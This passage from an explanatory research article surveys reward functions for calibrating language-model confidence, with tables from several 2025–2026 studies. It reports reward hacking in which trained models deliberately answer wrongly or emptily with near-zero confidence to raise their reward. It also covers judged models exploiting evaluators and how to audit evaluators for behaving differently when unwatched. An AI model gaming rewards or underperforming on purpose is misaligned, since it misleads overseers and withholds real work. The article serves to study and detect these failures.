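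The gap between 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 elsewhere is large. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

### When a wrong answer pays

Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic one can give a worse answer a higher average reward than the best answer. A correct answer now earns 1 + ln r and a wrong one earns ln(1 − r). Reporting p is still optimal for an answer that has probability p of being correct. The table shows the average reward for an honest report.

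| Chance of being correct | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus double Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic term, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence near zero. A larger bonus for correctness lowers this threshold, but no finite bonus removes it, because the slope of the logarithmic curve falls without limit near zero. A bounded penalty can create the same incentive. If the Brier penalty counts twice but the bonus stays at 1, a deliberately wrong answer gives a higher expected reward whenever the best answer has less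 than a 50% chance of being correct.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and gives a simple test for it. If the rule is proper, a developer only has to check that a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one for reports near zero. As the report rises, correct answers earn more and wrong ones less, so the gap between them is smallest at zero. Correctness plus Brier passes because both answers earn 0 there. Double Brier fails because the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, and the logarithmic term fails because the correct answer earns minus infinity.

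Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Adding up these quizzes for every t, with weight 2(1 − t), gives the correctness-plus-Brier reward. Reporting confidence r is equivalent to answering every quiz with t below r. An answer that is more likely to be correct has a higher expected score on each of those quizzes, so the model never gains by answering badly.

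Giving every threshold equal weight produces a reward of r for a correct answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. This is MacKay's earthquake rule, with a wrong answer in place of the earthquake. The rule passes the test at zero even though its penalty for confident mistakes is unlimited. The ordinary logarithmic term is therefore dangerous because of its unlimited penalty for correct answers given with low confidence.

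Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards to see whether it would find the exploit. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random, and on medium-difficulty mathematics problems from the DeepMath set.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
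| Plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Plus logarithmic at 0.19 weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% |
| Equal-weight quizzes | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 22.6% |

With the double Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, which is what we would expect if it were choosing which questions to fail. On DeepMath it stopped trying to solve the problems, in some cases answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

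Models do not always learn the exploit during training. On BigMath, another mathematics set, the double Brier term barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports mixed results for the logarithmic term. In a toy task of predicting which of five options would come up next, the model learned to name a nonexistent option and report 0% confidence on nearly every question. But on HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the logarithmic term reached 59.5% accuracy.

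Passing the test at zero does not guarantee good answers either. The equal-weight quizzes create no incentive to answer wrongly, but accuracy on medium DeepMath problems still fell from 39.4% to 22.6%. The logarithmic reward with a weight of 0.19 fails the test only for confidences below 1 in 203, and training with it barely reduced accuracy. Restricting reports to confidences above that level would make it pass the test.

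### The cost in accuracy

In practice, adding a Brier term to a correctness reward can lower accuracy, although honest confidence requires no loss of accuracy at the reward's optimum. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics and found that adding the Brier term lowered average accuracy on mathematics tests from 56.9% to 54.8% for one Qwen model, from 66.6% to 66.0% for a newer Qwen model, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On other kinds of questions, the three models' calibration error was still between 0.20 and 0.28.

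In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why accuracy and calibration can conflict during training. Correct responses tend to come with higher confidence, so a change that makes them more common usually raises average confidence too. But an overconfident model needs lower confidence to be better calibrated, so the two updates conflict. Their calculation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, though an increase in accuracy would itself narrow the gap between the two. The calculation therefore shows why training can be slow or uneven, but not that a model must give up accuracy to be calibrated.

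They address this by rewarding the reasoning only for correctness and the words that state the confidence only for calibration, much as OpenAI separates the reward for an answer from the reward for a confession. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of training for correctness alone and beat the correctness-plus-Brier reward by 4.3%. Calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

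Part of their calibration reward compares the stated confidence with the share of the model's responses to the same question that are correct. This share is less noisy than a single outcome, but it cannot teach the model to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If half of the responses are correct, the target is 50% for all of them. Tan and colleagues also point out that the reward is not a proper score, because it penalizes the absolute difference.

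In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also reports its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is correct, the model receives an extra penalty for any difference between the two numbers. If the answer is wrong, the extra penalty grows with the confidence it reported in its reasoning. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced calibration error on other kinds of questions to between 0.16 and 0.19. But this reward is not proper either. If both penalties carry full weight, a model with a 70% chance of being correct does best by reporting 58%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering the confidence of overconfident models, which would make a well-calibrated model too cautious.

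### Judging an answer that the model cannot change

The exploit disappears when the score is not used to train the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this by taking a model already trained for correctness and training it further on the Brier score alone. When the reward applied to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When it applied only to the analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy was 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. The same weights produced both the answer and the confidence, so training the confidence could have made the answers worse, but in this case it did not.

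A separate evaluator that reads finished answers cannot improve its score that way, so a developer can use any strictly proper rule, including the logarithmic one. *Calibrated Reasoning*, published in September 2025 by researchers at the chip company Cerebras, trained a verifier with this kind of reward. The verifier, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads a problem with two proposed solutions, explains its reasoning and rates each solution from 0 to 10. The mathematics data contained 3,634 such pairs from 628 problems, and the researchers held back 294 of the pairs for testing. They later added programming problems.

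The reward is the sum of the logarithmic scores for the two ratings. To avoid enormous penalties, the program first converts each rating v into the probability 0.1 + 0.08v. A verifier that gives a solution a 70% chance of being correct therefore does best with a rating of 7.5, not 7, and one that gives it a 90% chance or more does best with a 10. Anyone who uses the ratings as probabilities should apply the same conversion.

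Before training, the verifier gave high ratings to almost everything. Training widened the gap between its ratings of correct and incorrect solutions and made it much better at recognising when both solutions were wrong. This shows that the verifier can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it is weaker evidence that a given rating corresponds to the right probability.

The verifier also helped other models choose answers. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 77% accuracy with the verifier while generating a quarter less text than it needed for majority voting. Written feedback from the verifier raised a 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same competition from 65% to 71%, but slightly lowered the larger model's accuracy on the 2024 problems.

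When the researchers added programming problems, the ratings clustered around 5. They took this as a sign that the problems were too hard, so they allowed longer responses and removed the hardest problems. But 5 is also the best rating for a verifier to give when it cannot tell whether a solution works. Removing those problems may have made training easier, but it also removed the cases in which the verifier would have learned to give that rating when it was unsure.

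*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, published in November 2026 by the company FuturixAI, uses a proper score to adjust a judge's probabilities rather than to train the judge by reinforcement learning. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter model that gives, without writing any text, the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. The researchers adjusted these probabilities with a formula containing two numbers, which they chose to give the highest total logarithmic score on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. They then froze the judge and used its probabilities as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

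The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random numbers | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge worked about as well as the answer key. Its lead over the ordinary judge is within the margin of error, and each reward had only one training run. The difference in calibration is clearer. On 25,600 answers from the model in training, the calibrated judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge, although both had received the same kind of adjustment on the same labelled answers.

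### Five rules with the same optimum

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule matters when everything else stays the same. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast news events from articles published before a cutoff date. They trained it on 7,076 questions under each of five strictly proper rules and tested it on another 965. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because either could shift the optimum away from the honest report.

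Besides the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules, they used two rules from the beta family, which penalize small errors most heavily in a chosen part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) penalizes them most at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) around 50%.

| Rule used in training | Brier penalty | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |
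| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rules improved the forecasts. For comparison, a forecaster who knew that 28.5% of the test events happened and reported that number every time would have had a Brier penalty of 0.204. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because most of these events were unlikely and the rule barely penalizes errors far from 50%.

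The smaller differences are unreliable because the main comparison used one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues trained with the logarithmic and Brier rules three times each, the average Brier penalty was 0.1651 for the logarithmic rule and 0.1662 for the Brier rule, reversing their order in the main comparison. Runs with the same rule differed by up to 0.005.

The two rules still led to different kinds of error in the repeat. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide forecasting errors into consistent bias, missing information and random noise. Training with the Brier rule produced forecasts that contained more information about the events, while the logarithmic rule produced forecasts with less bias and noise. A principal who averages several reports may prefer the Brier-trained model, because averaging can remove much of the noise, while one who acts on single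 reports may prefer the model trained with the logarithmic rule. The evidence for both preferences comes from one base model and one set of questions.

### Tests for a trained evaluator

An overseer should first check the evaluator's calibration on audited outputs that were not used in training. These outputs should be a random sample of the work the evaluator will do. To estimate within five percentage points how often the evaluator's 80% reports are correct, the overseer needs about 250 audited outputs that received an 80% report.

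Calibration error alone can mislead. In the toy task from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model that always chose a nonexistent option had a calibration error of zero. Comparing an evaluator's proper score with the score for always reporting the average success rate on the same outputs shows whether an evaluator of other models' work adds any information. A model that judges its own answers also needs an accuracy test.

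The sample should include work of different difficulty, with separate results for each level. In the same study, the model trained only for correctness gave confidence levels between 85% and 100% on every kind of question. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where about 90% of its answers happened to be correct, but was badly overconfident elsewhere.

The overseer should repeat the check whenever the judged model changes, because the judged model may learn to produce errors that the evaluator misses. The FuturixAI researchers recorded the true correctness of every answer during training. When they trained on the full set of problems, the judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, and they saw no sign that the smaller model was learning to produce such errors. When they trained only on problems that the smaller model mostly failed, the judge's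 average probability was 28%, while the true accuracy was 17%.

The judge was also overconfident about computer code, where only 74% of the answers it rated above 90% were correct. Refitting its two numbers on 100 labelled programming answers reduced its calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. An overseer can refit them on a fresh labelled sample from each new version of the judged model. If the judge's average probability rises faster than the audited accuracy, the judged model may be exploiting the judge.

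None of the training studies described here tested whether an evaluator reports differently when it expects no audit. An overseer could test this by giving the evaluator the same outputs with three instructions, one announcing that every report will be audited, one announcing that none will be, and one that does not mention audits. Repeating each version several times would show how much the reports vary by chance. If the reports differ between versions by more than that, the overseer could audit the outputs to see which reports were closer to the truth.

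A model may disbelieve the announcement or recognise the test, so identical reports would not prove that it behaves the same way when nobody is checking. The overseer should therefore also keep auditing ordinary work at random, choosing what to audit only after the reports are in.
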